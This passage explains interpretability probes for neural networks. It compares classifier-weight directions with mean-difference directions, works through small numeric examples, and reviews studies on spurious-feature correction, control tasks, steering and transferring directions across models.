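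Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared these vectors with the true direction of a concept. They found that direction by making pairs of images that differed only in the concept, for example by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion, and taking the difference between the two images' activations. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three data sets, the pattern (the mean difference, for yes-or-no concepts) was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were. As expected, the weights were better at separating the images.

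A small example shows how the weights can mislead. Suppose a concept raises each of two units by 1, and the network's output is unit 1 minus unit 2. The two changes cancel, so the output doesn't depend on the concept. Suppose also that, apart from the concept's effect, the units vary independently and unit 2 has three times the variance of unit 1. The best linear probe for the concept then gives unit 2 a third of unit 1's weight, so its weight vector points along (1, 1/3). Moving the activations in that direction changes the output by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which wrongly suggests that the concept affects the output. Moving them along the mean difference, (1, 1), correctly leaves the output unchanged. Pahde and colleagues construct a similar case, in which the apparent sensitivity depends on the direction of the noise.

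The opposite mistake is also possible. If the output is unit 1 minus three times unit 2, moving the activations along the probe's weight vector, (1, 1/3), doesn't change the output, but the concept itself lowers the output by 2. Someone who used the probe weights to remove the concept's influence would wrongly think they had succeeded.

Pahde and colleagues tried to stop networks from relying on the timestamps. In one network, an attribution method assigned 62% of the prediction to the timestamp before correction. Correcting with the pattern reduced this share to 26%, while correcting with any of four kinds of classifier weights left it at 54% or more. In two other networks, no method reduced the share by more than three percentage points, so a better direction doesn't guarantee a successful correction.

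Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared a range of directions in a similar task. Their classifiers had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but in the training photographs every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. To discourage the classifiers from using the background, the team penalised changes in the output along an estimated background direction. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier got right least often.

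They also chose each direction to maximise how well it predicted the background, multiplied by a power of how much the activations varied along it, which is a different rule from the formula with λ. With a power of 0, only prediction counts, and the result is the weight vector of linear discriminant analysis. This direction gave the lowest accuracy, about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. A power of 1 gives the mean difference. Accuracy levelled off between powers of 1 and 2, then fell. At a power of 1.5, the non-linear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better than with the mean difference, so the mean difference was a good choice but not the only good one.

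### What can a successful probe show?

A successful probe might suggest any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the hidden states contain information about the concept, that the network uses this information, or that the probe's direction is how the network itself represents the concept.

High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present, but a probe that got 80% right might only be detecting a few words. The three-word spam filter, for example, classifies 151 of the 200 training messages correctly. To rule this out, one can train a second classifier on obvious surface features and compare its accuracy with the probe's. For the contradictory instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained one on the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions, and which side had asked for what. It reached 80%, 17 percentage points below the probe's 97%.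 When they shuffled the labels, accuracy dropped to about 50%.

Another check is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on altered labels that it can predict only by using something other than the concept. In the chain-of-thought experiment, early tokens were more often "recovering" than late ones, so a probe might have detected only a token's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position and trained new probes. The new probes ranked an average of 55% of pairs correctly in Llama and 53% in Qwen, compared with 84% and 80% for the real probes. Position therefore explains only a small part of the real probes' success.

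A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Suppose one unit's value is 2 or −2, equally often, for spam and always 0 for legitimate mail. Its average is 0 for both, so the difference in means is zero. Logistic regression also gives the unit a weight of zero, and it gives every message a 50% probability of being spam. Yet the unit's absolute value identifies spam perfectly. A later layer could recover the absolute value with two rectified units, one for positive values and one for negative ones.

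Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés, which might represent an applicant's gender without using it to make a decision. A probe could detect gender equally well whether or not the model used it. To find out, one would have to change the part of the hidden state that represents gender, leave the rest alone, and see whether the decision changed.

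Steering is an intervention of this kind, but almost any push can have some effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown", the mean difference in hidden states between trivia questions the models couldn't answer and ones they could. On questions that a model had previously got wrong with inconsistent answers, this raised the rate of replies such as "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The comparison shows that the direction matters, but not that the models rely on it without steering, because a push can produce hidden states that would never occur otherwise.

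The hardest claim to support is that a direction is the one in which the network represents a concept. Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculated three directions for the same concept in the same model. At their best layers, the mean difference was 81% accurate, logistic regression 92%, and the formula with λ close to zero 97%. The average cosine was below 0.1 between the mean difference and each of the other two, and about 0.3 between those two. All three directions contain information about which instruction the model will follow, but they can't all be the single direction in which the model represents it.

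The mean difference also depends on which examples the researcher compares. Subtracting the average hidden state for newsletters from the average for spam gives a different vector than subtracting the average for personal mail, just as "free" has a different weight of evidence when spam is compared with newsletters than when it is compared with personal mail. A researcher who compared spam with only one of these might mistake a difference in formality or length for the model's concept of spam.

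Finding that a direction from one network also works in another is some evidence that it isn't an accident of one model. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by fitting linear maps between their three models' hidden states on neutral text, then using the maps to transfer directions. Measured by accuracy above chance, transferred probes did 81% to 91% as well as the receiving model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The directions for detecting a concept may therefore correspond more closely across models than the directions for changing it. But the maps were less accurate on texts about the two concepts than on neutral text, so errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect.
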